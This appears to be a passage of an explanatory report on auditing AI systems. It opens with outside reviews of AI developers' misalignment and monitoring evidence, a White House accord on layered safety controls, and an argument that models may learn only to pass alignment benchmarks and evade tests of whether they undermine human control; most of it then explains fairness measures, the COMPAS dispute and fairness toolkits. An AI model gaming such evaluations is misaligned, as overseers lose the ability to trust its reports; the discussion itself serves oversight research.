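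The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

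A reader could quote this review as either a pass or a fail. Its agreement with Anthropic covers the models of that July and does not extend to a more capable successor, because the main reason for agreeing would no longer apply. Because the reviewers relied entirely on the company's account, the review would rank no higher than AAL-1.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was starting to receive much deeper access, like an employee's, and that the company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning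 threshold. Anthropic sets its own thresholds, and had updated the one for automated AI research since its previous risk report.

METR's better access made its conclusions harder for outside readers to check. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing, but readers can't retrace how it got from the evidence to those conclusions. The lightweight October review had no redactions.

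### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same thing, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

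The accord itself had no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December, which Stan lists:

| What each company agreed to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
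| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

Each company has to hire an auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, which is awkward for the auditor. Those standards are internal, so the six auditors may end up working from six different lists. The auditor's task has also become less clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, but in the White House statement carried by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, the auditor's role is to "monitor model safety". An audit could find that every control works without establishing how often the model does something dangerous.

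### Whether there is anything to audit against

Avani Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. Drawing on established assurance work, she proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, defined criteria and outside review of the auditors' quality. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if such rules became the norm. Her point about the missing definitions still holds, and it matches what Lam and colleagues observed among auditors of hiring tools.

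*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Ajeya Cotra works on METR's investigations but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. The companies' safety claims are also too vague to verify or disprove. If Cotra is right, better-qualified auditors would still lack a valid test to apply.

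Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then try out each other's methods, independent scientists could draw their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work. Agreed standards would come later. Anthropic, by contrast, says some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so evaluators should see it in confidence and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, but the November redactions show how far apart the two positions can be in practice.

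Brundage and colleagues propose starting audits now. Their assurance levels let an auditor publish a limited conclusion, labelled as such, while researchers develop the methods for the higher levels. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, with the power to revoke accreditation, and standard terms of engagement to stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency. Their proposal leaves open what an auditor should do when the only available criterion is a company's own policy and that policy is weak.

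Some US states are legislating on AI audits without waiting for agreement. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that had input into several of the bills, reports that Illinois now requires annual independent audits of frontier developers. California has ordered working groups to write standards for auditors and will bar unregistered firms from offering AI audits, and Virginia is studying a licensing scheme. The states may decide who can audit before they decide what audits should measure.

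The objection is strongest for claims about what a model would do in untested circumstances. Much of the accord concerns simpler matters, such as whether an internal team exists and reports to the board committee, and whether anyone fixed the problems it found. Auditors could write criteria for these today, in the style of Lam and colleagues. Two auditors applying those criteria to the same company should reach the same answer.

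## Choosing a measure for systems that select or score people

"Treating both groups equally" has several meanings. One auditor may compare how often a hiring system selects people from each group, while another may compare how often it is wrong about them. If the groups have different base rates, a system will usually fail at least one of these comparisons, so whether it passes an audit can depend on which measure the auditor chose.

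### Measures that compare groups

The five measures below cover most audits of systems that select or score people. Their formulas use the cells of the two-by-two table. A "positive" is a person with the trait the system is meant to identify, such as a qualified applicant or a defendant who will reoffend.

| Measure | What must be equal in every group | Complaint it captures | Data needed, besides each person's group |
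|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share selected: (TP + FP) / all | "You pick fewer of us" | Decisions |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate: TP / (TP + FN) | "You pass over more of our qualified people" | Decisions, and who was truly positive, even among those rejected |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate, and false positive rate: FP / (FP + TN) | "You make more mistakes about us" | Decisions and true outcomes for everyone |
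| Predictive parity | Precision: TP / (TP + FP) | "Your flag is wrong more often when it falls on us" | True outcomes for the people selected |
| Calibration within groups | Of the people with score *s*, a share *s* are truly positive | "The same score means something different for us" | Scores and true outcomes for everyone |

Researchers usually write these measures as probabilities, with D for the decision, Y for the true outcome, G for the group and S for the score. Demographic parity is then P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b), so members of both groups have the same chance of selection. Equal opportunity compares P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G) between groups, and equalized odds also compares P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G). Predictive parity swaps decision and outcome and compares P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G). Calibration requires P(Y = 1 | S = s, G) = s for every score *s* in every group.

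Demographic parity is the easiest measure to compute, and also the easiest to satisfy with poor selections. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object that a company can meet it by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. In the earlier hiring example, selecting eight more unqualified women would bring both selection rates to 50 per cent, but the software would still reject 40 per cent of the qualified women. A perfect predictor also fails demographic parity whenever the groups' base rates differ. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds, which a perfect predictor always satisfies, and equal opportunity, a weaker version for decisions where the positive outcome is an advantage such as a loan.

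Measures that use true outcomes need more data. A bank that knows only which of its borrowers repaid can compute precision but not the true positive rate. Equal opportunity also uses fewer cases, because it counts only people whose true outcome was positive. In the simulated audits of *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), this was one reason tests of equal opportunity on a standard income dataset were often inconclusive. If the company never recorded people's race or sex, an auditor can't apply any of the five measures directly, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out.

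### Measures that compare individuals

Equal rates for two groups don't prevent arbitrary treatment of the people in them. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) therefore proposed individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. The formal condition is D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where d(x, y) is how different persons x and y are for the task, and D(M(x), M(y)) is how different their chances of each outcome are. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

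This measure addresses the complaint "someone just like me got the job". To apply it, the auditor needs the system's output for each person and, above all, the distance *d*. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might set *d* or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. However, *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) argues that for a very large population, even writing down a suitable distance could be infeasible.

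Counterfactual fairness captures a different complaint: "you would have decided otherwise if I had belonged to the other group". Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that for a person with features x in group a,

P(D<sub>G←a</sub> = 1 | x, a) = P(D<sub>G←b</sub> = 1 | x, a),

where D<sub>G←b</sub> is the decision this person would have received as a member of group b. Their example is a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively, so the insurer overcharges them without ever asking about race. A paired test that changed only the customer's stated race would find nothing. Counterfactual fairness also changes whatever race influences, including the colour of the car.

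Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, a set of assumptions about what influences what. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that someone must first choose which imaginary worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. Researchers also disagree about whether the measure is distinct from demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) drew the reply *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). An auditor who reports counterfactual fairness should publish the causal model with the result, since a different model could reverse the result.

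### One system, opposite verdicts

Suppose software flags tenants it predicts will fall behind on their rent within a year. Two groups have 1,000 tenants each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall behind (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 250 (25%) |
| Flagged | 400 (40%) | 200 (20%) |
| Flagged and fall behind | 300 | 150 |
| Precision | 300 / 400 = 75% | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| True positive rate | 300 / 500 = 60% | 150 / 250 = 60% |
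| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 50 / 750 = 6.7% |
| Share of unflagged tenants who fall behind | 200 / 600 = 33% | 100 / 800 = 12.5% |

The software satisfies predictive parity and equal opportunity. It fails equalized odds because a reliable tenant in group A is three times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. It also fails demographic parity. If the flag brings a benefit, the selection rates are 40 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B.

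The developer can't remove the gap in false positive rates while keeping precision and the true positive rate equal. To see why, let *p* be a group's base rate and TPR its true positive rate. The share of the whole group who are true positives is *p* × TPR. Each true positive comes with (1 − precision) / precision false positives, which at 75 per cent precision is one for every three. Dividing the false positives by the share of the group who are truly negative, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

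FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.20 for group A and 1/3 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.067 for group B. Only *p* / (1 − *p*) differs between them. The selection rate is *p* × TPR / precision, so it doubles when the base rate doubles.

The developer could give up one of the equalities instead. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 6.7 per cent while keeping its precision at 75 per cent would cut its true positive rate from 60 to 20 per cent. The software would then miss 400 of the 500 tenants in group A who fall behind.

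### The incompatibility results and their exceptions

The equation comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which shows that if two groups have different base rates and a system has equal precision for both, its false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal across the groups. The one useful exception is a system that never flags anyone wrongly, which has a false positive rate of zero in both groups and can miss the same share of truly positive people in each. If the groups must also match in the share of unflagged people who are truly positive, only perfect prediction gives equal false positive and false negative rates.

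Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who are truly positive have the same average score in both groups.
- People who are truly negative have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the available data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. Equal base rates make the three conditions possible but don't guarantee them. Even meeting all three approximately requires almost perfect prediction or almost equal base rates. These limits apply however the scores are produced, whether by human judges or by software.

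Such conflicts are older than machine learning. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026), researchers on educational and employment tests found them in the 1960s and 1970s. The paper also shows what happens to each pair of conditions when base rates differ. A score with the same distribution in both groups and equal error rates at every cut-off has no predictive value. A score with equal error rates that also means the same thing in both groups has to be perfect. No score can have the same distribution in both groups and mean the same thing in both. The paper's new theorem is that passing any finite list of fairness criteria can't certify a system as fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, the system fails some other criterion, even when base rates are equal.

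These theorems don't tell an auditor how large the remaining unfairness will be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a formula for the total, which applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group shares

Imbalance is the gap between groups in average scores among people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the gap between groups in outcomes among people with the same score, both suitably weighted. The last term compares one group's share of the people who have the outcome with its share of those who don't. In the tenant example, flagged tenants get a score of 0.75 and the others 0.21, which are the shares of each who actually fall behind. The mean squared error is then 0.174. Group A makes up 67 per cent of the tenants who fall behind and 40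 per cent of those who don't, so the total is 0.174 × 0.267, or about 0.046. About 77 per cent of this total comes from the unflagged tenants, who have the same score but very different risks, and the rest comes from the false positives.

Making the software's predictions more accurate reduces total unfairness, while other changes can only move it from one kind to another. But the formula lets unfairness in opposite directions cancel out, so a small total can hide large unfairness in both directions.

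Some researchers have found ways around the theorems by changing their assumptions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes how Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar combined calibrated scores with equal error rates in the yes-or-no decisions based on them. The paper itself shows that predictive parity and equal error rates can coexist if people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Chouldechova's equation still holds in the resulting data, so unless every flag is correct, such a rule must make the base rates equal. An auditor can check whether it does.

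### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's 2016 investigation examined COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica called it biased against black defendants, and its developer, Northpointe, replied that it was unbiased. In effect, the two had audited the same system using different measures.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 and above as higher risk. They focused on the false positive and false negative rates. Northpointe used the same kinds of error but divided them by the number of people given each rating. The table applies both approaches to ProPublica's counts.

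| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| **ProPublica's measures** | | |
| Of those not arrested again, rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| **Northpointe's measures** | | |
| Of those rated higher risk, not arrested again | 37% | 41% |
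| Of those rated low risk, arrested again | 35% | 29% |

The 45 and 37 per cent figures both refer to the same 805 black defendants, whom COMPAS rated higher risk but who weren't arrested again. They are 45 per cent of the 1,795 black defendants who weren't arrested again and 37 per cent of the 2,174 rated higher risk. The two percentages are easy to confuse, and ProPublica's reply to the company at one point describes the 45 per cent as a share of the higher-risk black defendants.

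Northpointe argued that an unbiased score produces unequal error rates when groups have different distributions of scores. ProPublica accepted this but considered it incomplete, because a judge wants to know how much a high score means, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know the chance of getting one anyway.

Chouldechova's equation shows how much of the gap in false positive rates follows from the difference in base rates. The false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times that for white defendants. If precision and true positive rates had been equal, the difference in base rates alone would have made it 1.63 times as high. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS identified a larger share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants, though its slightly higher precision for black defendants partly offset this. Chouldechova estimated that equalising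 the false positive rates at equal precision would mean missing about 70 per cent of black reoffenders, up from 28 per cent.

Some critics thought a cut-off of 5 was too low, but Chouldechova found that large gaps in the error rates remained at higher cut-offs, so the cut-off wasn't responsible for the disagreement.

A mistake in ProPublica's data inflated the precision figures in Northpointe's defence but didn't affect ProPublica's main finding. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's two-year file left out recent defendants unless they had been arrested again, so it included 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded. Without them, the base rates fall to 43 per cent for black defendants and 30 per cent for white defendants, and precision falls from 63 to 55 per cent for black defendants and from 59 to 49 per cent for white defendants. The false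 positive rates, on which ProPublica's main finding rests, don't change because they are calculated only from people who weren't arrested again. Outsiders could find the mistake only because ProPublica had published the data.

### Which errors matter, and what the law requires

An auditor can start by asking which mistake hurts people. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) presents a fairness toolkit whose early users complained that it offered too many measures and no help in choosing. The developers added a decision tree to guide the choice. One question in the tree is whether the system's decisions will help or harm people. The tree leads to measures of false positives for harmful decisions and false negatives for helpful ones.

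If a city uses the tenant software to offer help with rent, the harm comes from missing tenants who fall behind. The software passes on this measure because it misses 40 per cent of them in each group. If landlords use the same flags to turn tenants away, the harm comes from flagging someone wrongly, and the software fails on that measure.

This approach still leaves a choice of denominator. Under the city's scheme, a third of the unflagged tenants in group A fall behind, compared with an eighth in group B, which looks like a clear failure. This measure, the false omission rate, is almost the same as a group's base rate when there are very few places, so it is then of little use for judging the model. Saleiro and colleagues chose it for a city that could help only 150 of about 400,000 people with repeated contact with the justice system. They reported a disparity of 1.6, based on rates of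 5.6 per cent for African Americans and 3.5 per cent for white people. The disparity would have been about as large whichever 150 people the model had picked.

The people affected may also weigh the errors differently than the auditor does. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants who focused on outcomes chose measures for different features of an AI system. None picked demographic parity, which experts often pick because it is easy to apply and common in compliance work.

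The law can dictate which measure an auditor uses. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule held back black employees and had little to do with job performance. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) stresses that this doctrine of disparate impact forbids only unjustified differences. A difference in selection rates is therefore a starting point, and the employer may still show that the job needs the requirement. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) offers a test that comes closer to measuring whether a difference is justified. It checks whether a ranking still depends on group membership after accounting for features relevant to the task, such as education. Someone has to decide which features are relevant, which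 is often what the parties dispute.

A system can pass the legal measure and still treat people badly, which is the objection to relying on the law. The impact ratio comes from US employment practice, and researchers now use it far beyond employment. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that reporting a single measure hides trade-offs. It cites a study by Sariola and colleagues in which adjusting hiring data to equalise base rates seemed to produce parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent. Legal rules can also conflict. Using a different cut-off for each group can equalise error rates, but US courts are suspicious of government decisions that explicitly depend on race.

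### Doubtful labels and the case against parity

Every measure except demographic parity and the two individual ones depends on the recorded outcomes, or labels. COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but the data record arrests. Chouldechova notes that US police clear about 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of the offenders in one group, some of the other group's "false positives" are people who reoffended without getting caught, and the measured error rates are wrong for both groups.

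An auditor who distrusts the labels can use demographic parity, which doesn't need them. But it counts every difference in selection rates as a fault, even when the groups actually differ in the outcome being predicted. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest finding a more reliable label, such as arrests for violent crime, though this changes the outcome being measured and leaves fewer cases. Kusner and colleagues would model how policing affects arrests, but the auditor would again have to defend a causal model. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations with different causes, which people might judge quite differently, can produce identical data on predictions, outcomes and groups. The auditor therefore needs evidence about how the labels came about, which the two-by-two table doesn't contain.

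Corbett-Davies and Goel reject parity as the goal. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, choose a cut-off by weighing the costs and benefits of the decision, and apply it to everyone. Error rates are a poor test of such a policy because they depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Suppose everyone's true risk is either 80 or 20 per cent, and a system estimates it correctly and flags everyone at 80 per cent. The false positive rate will be 20 per cent in a group where half the people are at high risk, but 2.7 per cent in a group where a tenth are. The rates differ even though every risk estimate is correct, and equalising them would mean treating people with the same risk differently.

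A system may need to use group membership to make accurate estimates. Women tend to reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. In ProPublica's data, 47.5 per cent of the women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of the men. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason.

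The weak point of this approach is the risk estimate. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a bank could discriminate with a calibrated score based only on an applicant's neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If borrowers of both races default equally often within each neighbourhood, the score is calibrated, but the bank still turns away creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier areas. They also accept that a single cut-off may be wrong where a decision affects more than the person concerned, as when a university values a diverse student body. An auditor who judges a system by its expected consequences therefore has to find out what information the score leaves out, which outputs alone won't show.

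## Running the same data through different fairness toolkits

Two auditors can compute the same measure from the same data and still report different numbers because their software compares different groups. This can happen with three free toolkits: IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360); Fairlearn, which Microsoft Research started and an open-source community now maintains; and Aequitas, the toolkit with the decision tree for choosing a measure. All three compute selection rates and the error rates from the two-by-two table.

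### Inputs, defaults and upkeep

| | AIF360 | Fairlearn | Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | True outcomes, predictions and the groups to compare | True outcomes, predictions and at least one group column | One table of predictions and group columns, with true outcomes if available |
| Measures | Dozens, from which the user picks | Any the user supplies, plus four ready-made ones | Six in the standard plots |
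| Comparison | "Unprivileged" against "privileged" people | Lowest rate against highest | Each group against a reference group |
| Threshold | None | None | A tolerance that the user can set |
| Help with small groups | Smoothing in two measures | Group counts and optional confidence intervals | Significance tests, and plots that can leave small groups out |
| Latest dated release | 0.6.1, April 2024 | 0.14.0, June 2026 | 1.0.0, January 2024 |

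AIF360 and Fairlearn calculate fairness measures and leave the user to judge the results, while Aequitas can also label the results fair or unfair. In Aequitas, a group passes a measure if the ratio of its value to the reference group's lies between 1 − τ and 1 / (1 − τ), where τ is the tolerance. In the example in Aequitas' *Understanding Output*, τ is 20 per cent, so ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 count as fair. If any group fails any measure, the report labels the whole model unfair, so adding groups or measures makes a failure more likely.

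A measure's name doesn't reliably indicate what it computes. "Statistical parity" usually means equal selection rates, but in Aequitas it compares each group's share of all the people selected, which Saleiro and colleagues call the predicted positive rate. A group one fifth the size of the reference group would get a ratio of 0.2 and fail, even if the software selected both groups at the same rate.

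AIF360 has three similarly named measures of the same error rates. In the earlier hiring example, the true positive rate was 20 percentage points lower for women than for men and the false positive rate was 10 points higher. The "equalized odds difference" is the larger gap, 0.20. The "average absolute odds difference" is the average size of the two gaps, 0.15. The "average odds difference" keeps the signs when averaging, so the gaps partly cancel and the result is −0.05.

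Mistakes in the input can also produce a plausible number. If a user gives AIF360's selection-rate ratio function the true outcomes but forgets the predictions, it returns the ratio of base rates, which for the hiring software would be 0.80 instead of 0.84. By default, the function also treats the group coded 1 as privileged and the outcome coded 1 as favourable. If women are set as the privileged group, the ratio is inverted to 1.19, and an auditor who checks only for values below 0.8 would miss even a large disadvantage to women.

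Only Fairlearn has had a release in the past two years. Version 0.14.0 came out on 7 June 2026, according to *fairlearn* on piwheels, a site that distributes Python packages. Most of the changes listed in Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* are upkeep, such as support for a newer version of Python. The latest AIF360 came out on 8 April 2024, according to piwheels' *aif360*, and version 1.0.0 of the toolkit by Saleiro and colleagues came out on 30 January 2024. An old release can still compute a ratio correctly, but it may stop working as Python and other packages change. An audit report should give the version number as well as the toolkit's name.

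### One table, six settings

Suppose a company's software has sorted applicants from three ethnic groups.

| | X | Y | Z | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Selected | 300 | 72 | 81 | 453 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 36% | 27% | 30.2% |

The next table applies the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to every result, although AIF360 and Fairlearn would leave that step to the auditor.

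| Toolkit and setting | What it compares | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360, ratio function with X as privileged | Y and Z together against X | 1.02 | Pass |
| AIF360, main class with Z as unprivileged and X as privileged | Z against X | 0.90 | Pass |
| Aequitas, largest group as reference | Y and Z separately against X | 1.20 and 0.90 | Pass |
| Fairlearn, "to_overall" option | Each group against all applicants | 0.84 | Pass |
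| Fairlearn, default | Lowest rate against highest, here Z against Y | 0.75 | Fail |
| Aequitas, group with the lowest rate as reference | X and Y separately against Z | 1.11 and 1.33 | Fail |

The ratio function in AIF360 takes only the privileged group as input and pools everyone else. Y and Z together have 153 selected out of 500, or 30.6 per cent, so the ratio is 30.6 / 30 = 1.02, which hides Z's low rate because Y's is high. In the toolkit's main class, the user specifies both the privileged and the unprivileged groups, and an example for an older version lists two groups together as unprivileged. If the auditor specifies only Z as unprivileged, the ratio is 27 / 30 = 0.90 and the calculation excludes Y.

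Fairlearn divides the smallest selection rate by the largest, which gives the lowest impact ratio, 27 / 36 = 0.75. With the "to_overall" option, Fairlearn compares each group's rate with the rate for all applicants, inverts any ratio above 1, and reports the smallest result. Here that is 30.2 / 36 = 0.84, which comes from Y, the group with the highest selection rate.

In Aequitas the reference can be the largest group, the group with the lowest value of the measure, or one that the user names. A sample run in its documentation uses the largest group in the COMPAS data, which is black defendants. The false positive rate that was 1.91 times as high for black defendants would then appear as a ratio of 0.52 for white defendants. The verdict is the same, but a reader who assumes that white defendants are the reference would misread who is worse off. In another Aequitas example, the user avoids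 this by naming white, male and 25 to 45 as the reference groups.

Each of these ratios has a legitimate use. Comparing Z with X suits a complaint that a minority does worse than the majority, while dividing the lowest rate by the highest suits a rule that no group may fall far behind any other. The pooled figure is the hardest to defend here because it treats Y and Z, which are separate groups, as one. Auditors should choose the comparison, like the measure and the threshold, before anyone sees the results, because one of these settings will usually give a pass.

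### Chance and small groups

A significance test asks whether a gap could easily have arisen by chance. For two selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the usual test statistic is

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. By convention, a gap is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen 5 per cent of the time if the underlying rates were equal. Ignoring the sign, z is 0.09 / 0.042, or about 2.1, for Z against Y, and 0.03 / 0.030, or about 1.0, for Z against X. Z therefore differs significantly from Y but not from X, and the choice of reference group decides the result of the test as well as the ratio.

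The significant result is evidence that the rates differ, but it does not show that the ratio is below 0.8, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of 0.75 runs from 0.58 to 0.97. The auditor may also have picked Y and Z because they had the highest and lowest rates, in which case the test should account for all three possible pairs of groups. A standard correction for this lowers the significance threshold from 5 per cent to 1.7 per cent. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3.2 per cent of the time, so it would no longer count as significant.

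Aequitas can test each group against the reference group, at the 5 per cent significance level by default. With X as the reference, it wouldn't test Z against Y. Fairlearn can estimate confidence intervals, if the user asks for them, by recomputing the measure on many random resamples of the data. AIF360's main class lists no methods for significance tests or confidence intervals.

Very small groups cause the largest disagreements. Suppose five people from a fourth group, W, also applied and the software rejected all of them. Fairlearn's default ratio drops from 0.75 to 0, while AIF360's pooled ratio drops only from 1.02 to 1.01. Aequitas reports a ratio of 0 for W if X is the reference, but it has to divide by zero if the reference is the group with the lowest rate, which is now W. Even if each of the five had a 30 per cent chance of selection, all five would be rejected about 17 per cent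 of the time.

Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* recommends showing the number of people in each group to help identify groups where random noise might matter. Aequitas has a minimum group size setting, but its documentation mentions this only for plots. An auditor who wants to exclude W from the verdict has to do so separately, and should state the exclusion rule and the number of people it leaves out.

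### When a rerun changes the recommendation

Running a toolkit twice on the same table with the same settings gives the same ratio, but an audit that also samples data or trains models involves random choices, so a second run can give a different result. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured how often this happens in audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one.

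The study used US census data for four prediction tasks, such as predicting people's income or employment. Each task had 28 ways of splitting the data into training and test sets, by year or by state, and five seeds, numbers that fix the random choices in a run. This makes 560 combinations. In each, the audit chose between five methods:

- ordinary training with no correction
- blending training records from different states and years
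- blending training records from different demographic groups
- reweighing, which gives training records different weights according to group and outcome
- threshold optimisation, which sets a separate cut-off for each group to bring their error rates together

The audit used four rules to recommend a method. One rule chose the method with the smallest gap in error rates among those whose accuracy was within one percentage point of ordinary training's. Tomar then hid some or all of the race and sex labels in ten ways and checked whether the recommended method changed. It did in 37.3 per cent of 22,400 comparisons. But when Tomar kept every label and reran the audit with another seed, the recommendation changed in 53.8 per cent of comparisons.

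The two figures aren't strictly equivalent, because the comparison with hidden labels kept the same seed and sampled rows and changed only the labels, while a new seed also drew different rows. If the reruns had used identical rows, the 53.8 per cent would probably have been lower, and some of the settings with hidden labels might have exceeded it. Hiding labels disturbed the recommendation less than repeating the whole audit did, but this doesn't show that missing labels are harmless, especially since Tomar hid them only from the methods and kept them for measuring the results. An auditor without labels couldn't measure the gaps at all.

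Even a count of changed recommendations can mislead when some of the models are identical. With every label hidden, reweighing and group blending produced exactly the same model as ordinary training, and the audit broke such ties alphabetically. The rate of changed recommendations rose to 60.2 per cent, apparently worse than the rate for a rerun, but counting identical models as one brought it down to 43.7 per cent.

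The study also found that, on average, threshold optimisation narrowed the gap in error rates between combined groups, such as black women and white men, by 8.7 percentage points but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both for the whole population and for the worst-off combined group. Reporting only the narrower gap would make this look like an improvement.

Tomar proposes nine items that such a report should disclose:

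1. Every method that the audit could have recommended.
2. The rule for choosing between them, including the accuracy tolerance and the way of breaking ties.
3. Which methods gave identical predictions.
4. How often the result changes when the audit is rerun with all labels present.
5. What share of the labels was available, and how many records had none.
6. Whether labels were missing at random or more often in some groups.
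7. The gaps between combined groups, next to those for race and sex alone.
8. The accuracy for the worst-off group, next to that for the population.
9. Which group is worst off, and how often this changes between runs.

The first three items on the list apply only to audits that choose between methods, but the rest would be useful in most reports on group differences. The fourth is hard to follow when labels are really missing, because it calls for a rerun with all of them. Tomar simulated the missing labels and hasn't yet tested the list with regulators or other intended readers.

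The fifth and sixth items can determine whether the software passes. In the example with X, Y and Z, suppose 60 of the rejected applicants from Z had left the question about ethnicity blank and the auditor dropped their records. Z's selection rate would rise from 27 to 33.75 per cent. X would then have the lowest ratio, 30 / 36 = 0.83, and the software would pass under Fairlearn's default.

### Auditing without group labels

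Often the group labels are missing for everyone. European privacy law restricts collecting data on things such as ethnicity, religion and health. The EU's AI Act allows an exception where such data are strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, but it is unclear how the two laws interact. Without labels, an auditor can ask a statistics office for figures on whole groups, infer each person's group from clues such as an address, or look for unequal treatment without naming any groups in advance.

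A Dutch case made it possible to check the last approach against the first. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used simple rules between 2012 and 2023 to decide which students to check for misuse. The rules gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, in vocational education or living close to their parents. They didn't include ethnicity, but they led to unequal treatment of students with a non-European migration background. More than 350,000 students received a score. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

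The organisation Algorithm Audit examined the rules in 2023, using totals by country of birth and origin supplied by the national statistics office. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) then audited the rules again with a clustering tool that doesn't need these data. They used records of 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019.

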